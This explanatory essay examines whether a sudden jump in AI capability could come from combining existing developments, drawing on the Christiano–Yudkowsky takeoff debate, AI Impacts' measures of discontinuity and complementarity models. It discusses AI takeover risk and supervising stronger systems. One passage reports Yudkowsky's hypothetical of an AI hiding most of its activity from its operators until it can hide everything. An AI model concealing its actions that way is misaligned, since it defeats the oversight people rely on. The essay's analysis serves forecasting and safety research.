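# Can a sudden jump in AI capabilities be predicted when existing developments are combined?

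## What does it mean to predict a jump from combining AI developments?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some writers call high-level machine intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. People who study its risks have argued for years about how it will arrive. Some expect AI to improve in many steps, perhaps very quick ones, so that the first AGI will be only somewhat better than the systems just before it. Others expect one or two advances to take AI from middling ability to something far more powerful. This disagreement is part of a wider debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming.

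Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, reviewed the reasons on both sides and found that most did not settle the matter. The remaining question was conceptual, about whether to expect a sudden jump in capabilities "when a set list of AI developments are brought together". Martin reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had argued for continuous progress, saw no independent reason to expect one. Martin added that any argument either way requires predicting how AGI will work before anyone has built it.

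### Developments and combinations

Martin uses "development" to mean something that AI cannot yet do, that AGI will need, and that might arrive all at once, as a paradigm shift does. A training run somewhat larger than the last one would not count. Martin takes four examples of possible pieces of AGI from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, the discovery of new kinds of action, and the management of one's own mental activity.

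It is hard to decide how much progress should count as one development. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a later model of these debates that Martin helped to write, suggests that AI has so far had three major paradigms (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. On that scale, each of Russell's four items might stand for a whole series of breakthroughs, and the modelers admit that they have no settled definition of a fundamental one. By changing the size of the units, a forecaster can describe any great advance as a combination of small ones, or thirty years of small advances as a single leap. Martin's words "a set list" are therefore important, because a forecaster who draws up the list after a jump can always find a combination to credit.

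Combining pieces means getting them to work inside one system, where each can use what the others produce. Suppose a system scores 10 on a broad scale of ability, and piece A alone would raise it to 15 and piece B alone to 20. If the gains simply added up, the system would score 25 with both pieces, so if it scores 90 instead, the other 65 points come from the combination. In the extreme case, one piece is a "missing gear", without which the others do little. Martin distinguishes gains from combination from a single big breakthrough that supplies nearly all the gain by itself.

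A large gain from combining A and B is a jump only if B arrives nearly finished, or if B adds almost nothing until it is finished. If engineers instead start with a crude B and improve it over ten years, with each improvement helping, the system that already contains A will climb gradually from 15 to 90.

### Four things people call a jump

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to view AGI as a "discontinuous moment" but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have tended to expect a discontinuity, called this messaging confusing in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* and asked what "continuous" is supposed to mean. The question is fair because people use "continuous" and "discontinuous" to mean at least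 four different things.

The simplest kind of jump is in the level of capability, where one advance puts AI well above its past trend and progress may then continue at its old pace. Another is a jump in the rate of growth, where the curve turns sharply upward without a step. Martin counts both as discontinuities. Both happened at once in aviation in 1956, according to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for guidance about AI. The Fairey Delta 2 jet set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record then grew by an average of 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. A change in rate alone would have been harder to notice at the time, because it takes several new records to tell a steeper trend from a lucky year.

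Martin also mentions a sudden gain in the ability to use an overhang, which is a resource that was already plentiful before the development that can exploit it. For example, an AI that suddenly understood language as people do could read every existing book. Such a gain would cause a jump in the level of capability, the rate of growth, or both.

Growth can also be extremely fast and still continuous. Martin's example is world economic output over ten thousand years, which roughly follows a hyperbola. On a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden, yet it lies on the curve. Let A be the capability of AI and let it grow at the rate dA/dt = kA^γ, where k is a positive constant. If γ equals 1, growth is exponential. If γ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and A approaches infinity at a finite date. Some growth falls between the two. For example, dA/dt = A ln A outruns every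 exponential but still gives a finite value at every date. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that researchers have neglected these intermediate cases, and that truly vertical growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly toward zero.

None of these curves skips a level on the way up, so recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next, is not in itself a jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the two separately and allows for either without the other. But AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges that a fast enough feedback loop would be much like a discontinuity from a human point of view.

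In the remaining sense of a jump, a test score or a social effect leaps while the underlying ability rises smoothly. This sense is the easiest to mistake for a change in AI itself. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve a little every year until one of them can reach the next island. Similarly, Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, sixteen years of gains in speed counted towards the transatlantic record all at once, and they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Exam scores can jump in the same way. If an answer takes ten steps and earns a mark only when all ten are right, a system that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will answer about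 3 percent of the questions correctly. At 90 percent a step it will answer 35 percent correctly, and at 98 percent a step, 82 percent.

AI Impacts argues that thresholds of this kind should produce jumps in economic value less often than one might think. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 meters per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but the guns' value for money would hardly change because their price would rise too. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also depends on makers being able to foresee the threshold, which is less obviously true of AGI than of bullets.

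### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above an extrapolation of its past trend, and measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. For example, if the best AI score on a test has been rising by 10 points a year and a new release raises it by 50, that release equals five years of progress.

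AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also corrects for the time since the previous record. If the release came a year after that record, one of those five years of progress was expected anyway, so the discontinuity is four years. In general, the size of a discontinuity is the gain divided by the past yearly rate of progress, minus the years since the last record. A score that stayed flat for a century and then made all its expected progress in an afternoon would therefore show no discontinuity. When the past trend is exponential, the calculation uses ratios. If a measure doubles every two years, an eightfold jump is three doublings, or six years of progress.

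AI Impacts first illustrated the idea with computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and its records showed a jump in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. A later AI Impacts study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to faster computers, and both changes seem to have contributed. Someone who saw only the rating list would have seen a single jump, not two ordinary improvements that happened at the same time. The jump was also fairly small. AI Impacts originally counted a discontinuity as large if it exceeded around ten years of progress, and found that such advances were rare. Its later work calls discontinuities of at least ten years "substantial" and those of at least a hundred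 "large".

Any measure that starts at zero jumps when the first instance appears, so counting these jumps would make jumps universal and uninformative. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Since there had been no earlier progress, that step equaled infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. The first AGI will likewise take the number of AGIs from zero to one. AI Impacts argues that if the first AGI matters, it should also affect some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that the jump to look for is in that measure.

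Whether a development counts as a jump depends on which trend the forecaster fits to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing linearly or exponentially. Grace found that the sizes of Royal Navy warships fit a hyperbola better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. A reader objected that continuity is not a feature of the world. Martin replied that continuity is a vague, high-level notion about whether existing trends carry on, and that it works better for making predictions than for understanding the past. That seems right, so forecasters should name the measure and the trend before the result is known.

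A jump can be measured against calendar time or against the inputs to AI development. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, assumes that general AI capabilities will not jump relative to computing power, research effort and data, but makes no such assumption about progress per year. If AI took over AI research and a decade's worth of progress arrived in twelve months, AI Impacts would record a nine-year discontinuity. Shah and colleagues would not count this as a jump, because research effort would also have grown greatly and produced about as much progress as expected. A jump from combining existing developments might well count on both measures, since combining them could require little extra computing power or research effort.

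### Two kinds of prediction

Someone who calls a jump predictable may mean only that some jump will probably occur on the way to AGI. The base rate, or how often jumps occur in comparable technologies, could support that claim without any knowledge of how AGI works. A much bolder claim would specify which combination will cause the jump, when it will happen, and how large it will be. Martin asks what to expect if a given list of developments is combined, without specifying a date, so the question falls between these two claims.

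The bolder kind of forecast is sometimes possible. An intercontinental missile coasts unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must reach about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace argues that anyone who watched rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted that the speed record for delivering weapons across the ocean would jump once rockets had the range, as it did in 1957. Physicists did not foresee a similar jump in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. They took the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a new compound was found to superconduct above 90 kelvin. The rocket forecast needed a known threshold and a visible trend toward it, and people disagree about where any threshold for AGI lies.

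The answer matters because some methods for keeping AI safe depend on capabilities improving in small steps. In one family of proposals, groups of weaker AI systems supervise a slightly stronger one. Martin observes that this could work even in a very fast takeoff if progress is continuous, but that a big jump would leave the supervisors too far behind the system they check. Developers would then have to get the AI's values right in a single attempt. The approach of Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are rare, are limited to narrow abilities and do not take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. They also note that less predictable gains require wider safety margins, until adequate protection becomes impractical. A developer who knew only that a jump was likely would need those margins at every release, while one who knew which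 combination might cause it could build tests and controls before putting the pieces together.

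## What did Christiano claim, and on what grounds?

Martin took his account of Christiano's view from "Takeoff speeds", an essay Christiano published in February 2018. Most of the essay is about how fast AI will change the world economy. The idea that AGI needs some last crucial ingredient is only one of nine arguments Christiano considers and sets aside.

### The case for a slow takeoff

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, by which he means that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, output would double within a single year without first completing a four-year doubling. Scott Alexander, a blogger who summarized the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, which means growth of just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth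 of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent.

The name "slow takeoff" is misleading, because Christiano expects AI to have large effects sooner than his opponents do. He thinks weaker systems will have transformed the world before anyone builds a powerful AGI. His opponents, as he describes them, picture a world much like that of 2018, except that one developer is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Christiano also accepts that AI will eventually do AI research and that runaway growth will follow, so he and his opponents disagree about what happens before then.

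His basic argument is that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact". If both premises are true, a worse AGI comes first and causes much of the change, so the full version arrives in a world that has already adjusted to something similar. The second premise matters more for the question of combining parts, because without it the worse versions might well come first but be useless.

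Developers have a reason to build the worse versions because they can profit from them. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AGI that could merely transform the world, since they would have made enormous profits during those six months.

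He thinks that the history of technology supports this reasoning, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also names the standard that would change his mind. If the arguments for a fast takeoff were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to be a discontinuity, he would find them fairly persuasive. He rates the comparison between humans and chimpanzees as the best of the nine, though still a weak analogy. His answers to the other eight are short:

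- AGI will be a side effect of other work. Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily in it.
- AGI depends on a secret sauce, a key insight that supplies most of general intelligence. Christiano asks why it would. He thinks that this pattern is uncommon in history, and that past AI applications, the closest comparison, owed relatively little to key insights.
- AI will improve radically once it becomes universal, meaning that it can go on learning to do anything, given enough time. Christiano expects designers to reach that point early, with systems still too weak to transform anything, because they will give up speed or cheapness to get something so useful.
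- Understanding arrives all at once, because everything in the world connects with everything else. Christiano again asks why, and is unsure whether there is anything in the argument.
- Companies will deploy AGI far faster than they deploy today's AI. A worse AGI, he replies, will take an intermediate time.
- AGI will improve itself. A worse AGI will do so earlier and more slowly.
- Training one very large model will produce a jump. Somebody will have trained a slightly worse model before that.
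- Output will leap when the last human leaves a process. By then, Christiano thinks, the remaining humans will be adding modestly to output and will not be a sharp bottleneck.

Christiano concludes that each of these arguments is consistent with continuous change, so even together they do not undermine it. This inference is hasty, because evidence can be consistent with a theory and still count against it. A wet street, for example, is consistent with a passing street-cleaning truck, but it is better evidence of rain. Christiano would need to show that the considerations on his list are about as likely if AI progress is continuous as they are if a jump is coming, which is much harder than showing that they could fit with continuous progress.

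### Christiano's words and Martin's paraphrase

Martin wrote that Christiano "just states" that there seem to be no independent reasons to expect a jump when a fixed list of developments comes together. The closest passage in the essay is the answer about the secret sauce, where Christiano says he does not see why AGI would depend on a secret sauce more than other technologies do, "unless we accept one of the other arguments". Martin's word "independent" probably refers to that exception. For example, if understanding did arrive all at once, that would be a reason to expect a secret sauce, but the reason would depend on another argument.

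Martin uses the word in much the same way elsewhere in his post. He considers the claim that some AI systems will fizzle out when they try to design better AI, while slightly better systems will go on improving without limit. Such a threshold would produce a jump, but Martin says the claim needs "an independent justification". Someone who predicts a jump because AI will suddenly become able to improve itself has assumed the threshold, which is what the two sides disagree about. An independent reason would explain why the threshold exists. It might be a fact about how memory and planning work that makes each nearly useless alone.

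Even so, the paraphrase makes Christiano sound surer than he was. Saying that there is no independent reason suggests that someone has searched and found nothing. Christiano had found no argument that convinced him, but he wrote that he did not yet understand the core arguments or intuitions for a fast takeoff. He suspected that his list omitted or misstated the real ones, and he asked people who held them to explain. Martin comes closer to Christiano's position later in the same post, where he says that Christiano finds MIRI's conceptual arguments too murky to be persuasive.

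### AI Impacts and the effect of investment

Christiano pointed his readers to work by AI Impacts on the same subject. AI Impacts had found no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where the base rate is very low. It called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed. Christiano and AI Impacts reached similar conclusions, but AI Impacts relied more on counting past cases and Christiano more on what a profit-seeking developer would do.

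AI Impacts also lists findings that would change its mind. One argument it considers for a sudden jump is that intelligence is a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it will make enormous progress in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities have been rare. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple compared with other inventions, and if a better search of history showed that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

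Some people make another argument, which bears more directly on combining parts, that AGI cannot come in versions that work badly. AI Impacts says it does not understand the basis for this well enough to relay it, a response much like Christiano's "why?". It does suggest one possible basis, that AGI might develop through useless precursors, as half a word processor is of no use to a writer. Against the general argument, it offers humans as a counterexample. If an ideal AGI would be much smarter than people, then people are already a working example of a lesser general intelligence. This shows that lesser versions can exist, but not that developers will build one on the way to an ideal AGI.

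AI Impacts' gun example, in which the price of guns rises with their usefulness, is a variant of Christiano's point about profits. Applied to AGI, the argument implies that if developers know the last missing piece will multiply the value of everything else, they will spend money on it until its cost offsets most of the gain. Christiano made a similar point in 2021, saying he is surprised when research yields something worth far more than it cost, although he would accept even a tenfold return in a case chosen because it worked well.

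AI Impacts finds some support for its argument in nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Even so, the argument offers little reassurance. A developer who had to supervise a new AI system would care about the equivalent of the bullet's speed, and investment does not smooth that. Investment may even help cause the jump by funding an advance that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

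### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and the best-known defender of a fast takeoff, wrote a running commentary on "Takeoff speeds" in September 2021. Much of it concerns the burden of proof. Yudkowsky says that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and finds a reason to excuse each exception, but never argues for the default itself. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, and asks how readers would react to an essay that instead assumed a fast takeoff and showed that each argument for a slow one might fail.

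The complaint is partly fair. Christiano appeals to a historical track record, but Alexander notes that he gives no examples of specific technologies, although other writers had collected plenty. Christiano does explain why he expects smooth progress, arguing that people who want a useful product will improve whatever makes it useful as early as they can. Martin thought that a technology picked at random should be expected to progress continuously, but that history contains enough exceptions that the other side doesn't bear a "colossal burden of proof".

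Yudkowsky's main substantive objection is to the essay's second premise. He argues that an AI built with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the finished system's intelligence, and that 95 percent of the technology need not produce even 10 percent of the effect. He asks for an example of a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also says the Wright brothers did not build earlier prototypes that flew 80 percent slower. He admits that some precursor can always be found afterwards, but thinks this is no comfort if the precursor did nothing.

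This is the missing-gear argument, which Yudkowsky explicitly applies to combinations. When Christiano asked for canonical examples of a secret sauce, one of Yudkowsky's examples was AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. By his account, it shocked specialists because only DeepMind knew how to combine its many pieces, which had precedents scattered around the field. He also imagined a developer who assembles perception, a library of concepts and two kinds of memory, adds reflection, and gets a general intelligence that improves further with more hardware.

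Yudkowsky adds that AI's effects can jump even when its abilities do not. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Regulation could also delay AI's effects, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour saves little time if approval takes years. AI's progress might therefore barely affect the economy until an AI became powerful enough to ignore regulators. For this reason, Yudkowsky rejects world output as a measure of what is coming.

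Yudkowsky's last objection is to the view, shared by Christiano and AI Impacts, that everyone can see which line of research leads to AGI and many developers are already paying for it. He thinks important inventions often begin outside a field's most active areas. If few people believe in the path to AGI, somebody might spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else has spent a hundred million, even if trillions have been invested in related kinds of AI.

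### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered in a live conversation on the same day. He dropped any claim about percentages of technology, saying he had no strong view on them. He claimed instead that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the first world-ending AI. If an AI could bring about an intelligence explosion in a day, years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that one would have caused the explosion.

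This helps him answer the Bitcoin example, but it restates his conclusion more than it defends it. Someone who believes in a missing gear will say that the earlier system could not have caused an explosion without that gear, even in a century.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that starts working only after someone tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this would happen "all the time for individual AI projects", but said it would not happen to the best systems in the world, because their developers have already found the easy large gains.

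This argument is the closest Christiano came to answering Martin's question, and it does not depend on intelligence building up gradually. A system that is behind can improve suddenly when its laboratory adds a missing piece that already exists elsewhere. The best system in the world can improve suddenly only if it gains a piece that no leading developer had before, even in crude form. Whether such a piece exists depends partly on how AGI works and partly on how thoroughly people have searched. Yudkowsky's objection about neglected paths concerns the thoroughness of the search.

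Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about Go in the same way. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added very little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the previous records. He estimated the jump at a few years of progress, and expected nothing similar once an industry had invested trillions of dollars. But he said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

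Yudkowsky often said that events had caught gradualists by surprise. Christiano replied that nobody could take credit for this without saying beforehand what they expected, and he offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky answered that they would both extrapolate the same trends over the next few years, because he expected business to go on more or less as usual until the world began to end.

In a later online exchange, Christiano tried to derive a test from this. He supposed that believers in a fast takeoff expect general AI systems to be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year when explosive growth begins, with each of the six factors of ten in that range equally likely. If revenue passes $1 billion without explosive growth, two of the six are ruled out. The chance of getting that far was only two-thirds under the fast-takeoff view but nearly 100 percent under the slow-takeoff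 view, so the odds shift by a factor of 3/2 toward slow. At $100 billion the total shift would be a factor of 3, which would lower an initial 30 percent credence in a fast takeoff to 12.5 percent.

The researcher he was debating rejected the premise. That researcher believed in a fast takeoff but had never held any view about the revenue of non-AGI software, and thought it had been obvious for decades that such software could earn a billion dollars. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also predict that lesser systems will not transform the world first. He seems right, but that prediction is about the top of the revenue range, so revenue of $1 billion hardly tests it.

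### His credences and his views in 2026

In comments on the 2021 debate, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent by his own test, and gave 10 to 20 percent to the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. Alexander reports a figure of about one third for a fast takeoff, and says Christiano is a gradualist only by comparison. These estimates are hard to reconcile with a confident claim that there is no reason for a jump.

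Christiano had also said that he chose the test so that a fast takeoff would break any plausible historical precedent. A commenter pointed out that AI Impacts, using one set of estimates of past world output, had found two occasions around the agricultural revolution when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded the mistake, though he doubted the numbers.

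By November 2026, Christiano was far more worried about the near future. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He called the odds "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

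Christiano is not forecasting a discontinuity in any of this. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the short-term danger that most concerns him is the increasing automation of AI research, which would rapidly increase the amount and quality of labor going into it. He had accepted the same runaway growth in 2018, but on a later timeline. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano did say that there is "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth, but he was talking about how badly society would cope with such speed and why it would need to slow down. He also told the Toronto audience that the previous few months had brought roughly the signs one might expect shortly before a disaster, which someone who expected AGI to arrive without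 warning would not count on seeing.

His new timing does threaten the economic test. Suppose superintelligence arrives by late 2027 and world output doubles within the following year. For a four-year doubling to come first, output would have had to grow by about 19 percent a year since around 2023. At the usual 3 percent a year, it grows by about 13 percent over four years. In that scenario, the test would count the takeoff as fast even if AI had passed through every intermediate level of ability. Christiano had allowed for this possibility in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked him about a world that collapsed as early as 2025. He answered that his prediction would then be wrong, because important assumptions behind it would have failed.

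## When does adding one more part make a whole system jump?

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI with one part missing may be nearly useless, while Christiano expects a slightly worse AGI to have almost as much impact as the finished one. Their disagreement is partly about arithmetic. Suppose a system has five parts, each scored from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as it can be). Four parts score 1 and the fifth scores 0.2. Engineers then raise the fifth part to 1. How much the whole system improves depends on the rule for combining the five scores.

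If the system's score is the average of its parts' scores, it rises from 0.84 to 1, which users might barely notice. If it is the product of those scores, or the lowest of them, it rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.

| Rule | Fifth part at 0.2 | Fifth part at 0.6 | Fifth part at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the parts | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Product of the parts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Worst part (minimum) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

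The jump disappears if the fifth part improves in small steps. If engineers raise it by 0.1 a year, the product and the minimum also rise by 0.1 a year, and the system takes eight years to get from 0.2 to 1.

The product and minimum rules give different results when several parts are poor. Suppose all five parts start at 0.2 and engineers raise them to 1, one at a time. Under the minimum rule, the score stays at 0.2 through the first four upgrades and rises to 1 with the fifth. Under the product rule, each upgrade multiplies the score by five. The first adds only about 0.001 and the last adds 0.8, so the last looks like a jump on an ordinary graph. On a logarithmic graph, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, all five upgrades look the same size. A forecaster who accepts the product rule therefore has to decide whether absolute or proportional gains matter.

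Progress can also be steep without any part arriving suddenly. If all five parts start at 0.2 and each improves by 0.1 a year, their product is only 0.08 after four years. It reaches 0.33 after six years, 0.59 after seven and 1 after eight. Most of the gain comes in the last two years, but the system still passes through every level in between.

### Complementary parts

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the product rule to explain why small differences in workers' skill can produce large differences in output and wages. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a worker's quality q is the share of a product's value that survives the worker's task, on average. A q of 0.95 might describe someone who ruins one item in twenty,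 or someone who takes 5 percent off the value of every item. With n tasks, expected output is

K^a × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where K is capital, a measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone works perfectly.

Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good chef. This assumption matters for AI because software is easy to copy. If a thousand copies of a poor planner could together plan as well as one good planner, poor planning would hold a system back only until someone bought enough computers to run the copies.

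In the product rule, improving one part is worth more when the other parts are better. Economists call such parts complements. Kremer concludes that firms with excellent workers in every other task will bid the most for an excellent worker in the last one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with four excellent parts and one poor part has a very strong incentive to fix the poor one, and would probably have started long before the other four were perfect. Complementarity makes a late part valuable, but it also strengthens the incentive that, in Christiano's argument, keeps progress smooth. If the fifth part is still at 0.2 when the rest are finished, that is probably because it is very hard to improve or because nobody has recognized what it is.

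Economists measure how strongly parts complement each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The system's score is close to the average of its parts when σ is very large and close to the minimum when σ is near zero. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61 for the tasks that make up AI research. With that value, a system whose fifth part is at 0.2 scores 0.62, so perfecting the part makes the system about 60 percent better, not five times better. But if the fifth part is absent, and so at zero, the whole system scores zero for any σ of 1 or less.

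Economists often use complementarity to argue that AI's effects will come late. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links", the tasks that machines do badly, restrain explosive growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A jump is still possible, because a system that one part has held back for years will improve suddenly if that part arrives fully developed. Jones also points out that weak links may bring the risks of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link in a chain. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and poor at everything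 else could still help someone hack the financial system.

The order of tasks can make the use of AI jump as well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies Kremer's theory to automation and finds that firms may automate a whole chain of tasks at once. For example, suppose three tasks follow one another, and a person has to check the AI's work whenever it hands over to a human. If a check takes as long as a task, automating only the middle task saves no time, but automating all three replaces three tasks with one check. A firm might therefore use no AI while the technology slowly becomes more reliable, and then hand over the whole chain. The amount of work AI does would jump even though its capabilities had improved gradually.

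### What a jump requires

If adding a last part is to make a whole system jump, four things must be true:

- The parts are complements, so that the poor one holds back the rest.
- The other parts are ready. If they are only at 0.5, perfecting the fifth raises the product from 0.0125 to 0.0625, which is still a poor system.
- The last part arrives in one step, with no long series of useful but worse versions.
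- Nothing crude can do its job in the meantime.

The last of these is easy to overlook. If people can do the fifth part's job at a quality of 0.7, the system already works at 0.7 and the finished part adds only 0.3. Many AI systems have worked this way, with a person planning a project and the AI carrying out the steps. But a stand-in can do well on one measure and badly on another. A person who reviews an AI's plans once an hour might keep the quality of the plans at 0.9 while limiting the system to a hundredth of the speed it could reach alone. Replacing that person would then improve quality slightly but make the system a hundred times faster.

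Christiano mainly denies that the last part will arrive in one step. He expects designers to build crude versions of any very useful part early, so he can accept the product rule, under which a system with its fifth part at 0.9 scores 0.9. But in Yudkowsky's examples, the last part stays at zero until somebody discovers it.

Martin described the disagreement somewhat differently. He imagined an AI that is good at perception, language and learning but merely adequate at managing its own mental activity. He thought Christiano would expect this AI to be reasonably capable, while MIRI would expect it to be much less capable. That is a disagreement about complementarity, which calls for different evidence. To test for it, researchers can weaken one part of a working system and see how much the rest can still do. Such an experiment would not show whether the part first appeared in a crude form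 or all at once.

### Few breakthroughs, a missing gear or spare hardware

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 model by Martin and Eth, sets out several ways for AI to jump around the time of the first AGI. The first question in the model is whether hardware or software will be the last requirement to be met. If it is hardware, the next question is whether an AI with slightly too little computing power is almost as capable as AGI. In that case, a jump requires the relationship between computing power and ability to break from its earlier trend.

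If software comes last, a jump can occur simply because few breakthroughs remain. The modelers assume that the remaining breakthroughs are all about the same size, so each one covers half of the remaining distance when two are left and a fiftieth when fifty are left. People disagree about how many are left. The parts don't have to be complementary for this kind of jump, because even under the averaging rule a system improves a lot when one step supplies half of what it lacks. But the steps must be indivisible. If researchers could make half of a breakthrough and benefit from it, having few breakthroughs left would not imply a jump.

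Software could also cause a jump through a missing gear. Martin and Eth give whole brain emulation as a likely example, which means copying a brain in software closely enough that the copy thinks as the original did. They expect a project 99 percent of the way to an emulation to have far less than 99 percent of its abilities. The example fits the conditions for a jump fairly well, because one error in the model of a neuron could leave the copy producing noise even when the computers and the brain scan are ready, and it is hard to think of a crude substitute for an accurate model. Researchers might emulate a mouse first, but an emulated mouse could not do a tenth of a person's job. The example shows that a missing gear is possible for one kind of AGI, but it is weak evidence about systems that learn from data, which often give worse but usable answers when their training is incomplete. *Takeoff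 Speeds and Discontinuities* accordingly makes the chance of a missing gear depend on the kind of AGI that people build.

A jump can also start at AGI and go beyond it. The first AGI might overshoot human ability, or a hardware overhang might let its owner run it on a huge scale at once. Suppose the program needs 1,000 chips and its developer owns a million. The developer can run 1,000 copies on the first day, or perhaps fewer copies at higher speed. If the program needed all million chips, the developer could run only one copy until it got more. The product rule applies here too, because the total work done is the number of copies multiplied by what each can do, and hardware is the part that was ready early. If an earlier program had worked 90 percent as well, it would already have put those chips to use, and the new one would add little.

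These jumps would also affect how many projects have AGI. The modelers think that after a discontinuity, only one project would very likely have AGI at first, because one would presumably get there before the others. If progress is continuous, several projects could have similar systems, although high fixed costs might still keep the number small.

People often confuse a missing gear with a secret sauce. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki entry that collects arguments on the subject, says the final piece can be small if it is a missing gear, whereas a secret sauce is a huge conceptual breakthrough. In the five-part example, if the system's score were a weighted average in which the fifth part counted for 80 percent and the others for 5 percent each, raising the fifth part from 0.2 to 1 would add 0.64 whether the others were at 1 or at 0.2. The fifth part would be a secret sauce, since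 its value would not depend on the other parts. Under the product rule, the same improvement adds 0.8 if the others are at 1 and about 0.001 if they are all at 0.2. The jump comes from combining the parts only in this second case.

The wiki entry also describes a more general idea, the payoff threshold. For example, an AI with an IQ of 30 might be useless for AI research, while one with an IQ of 35 could automate some part of it. The entry leaves open whether this is logically the same as a missing gear. The two seem different, because steady improvement in every part could carry a system over a threshold without any one part being the missing gear.

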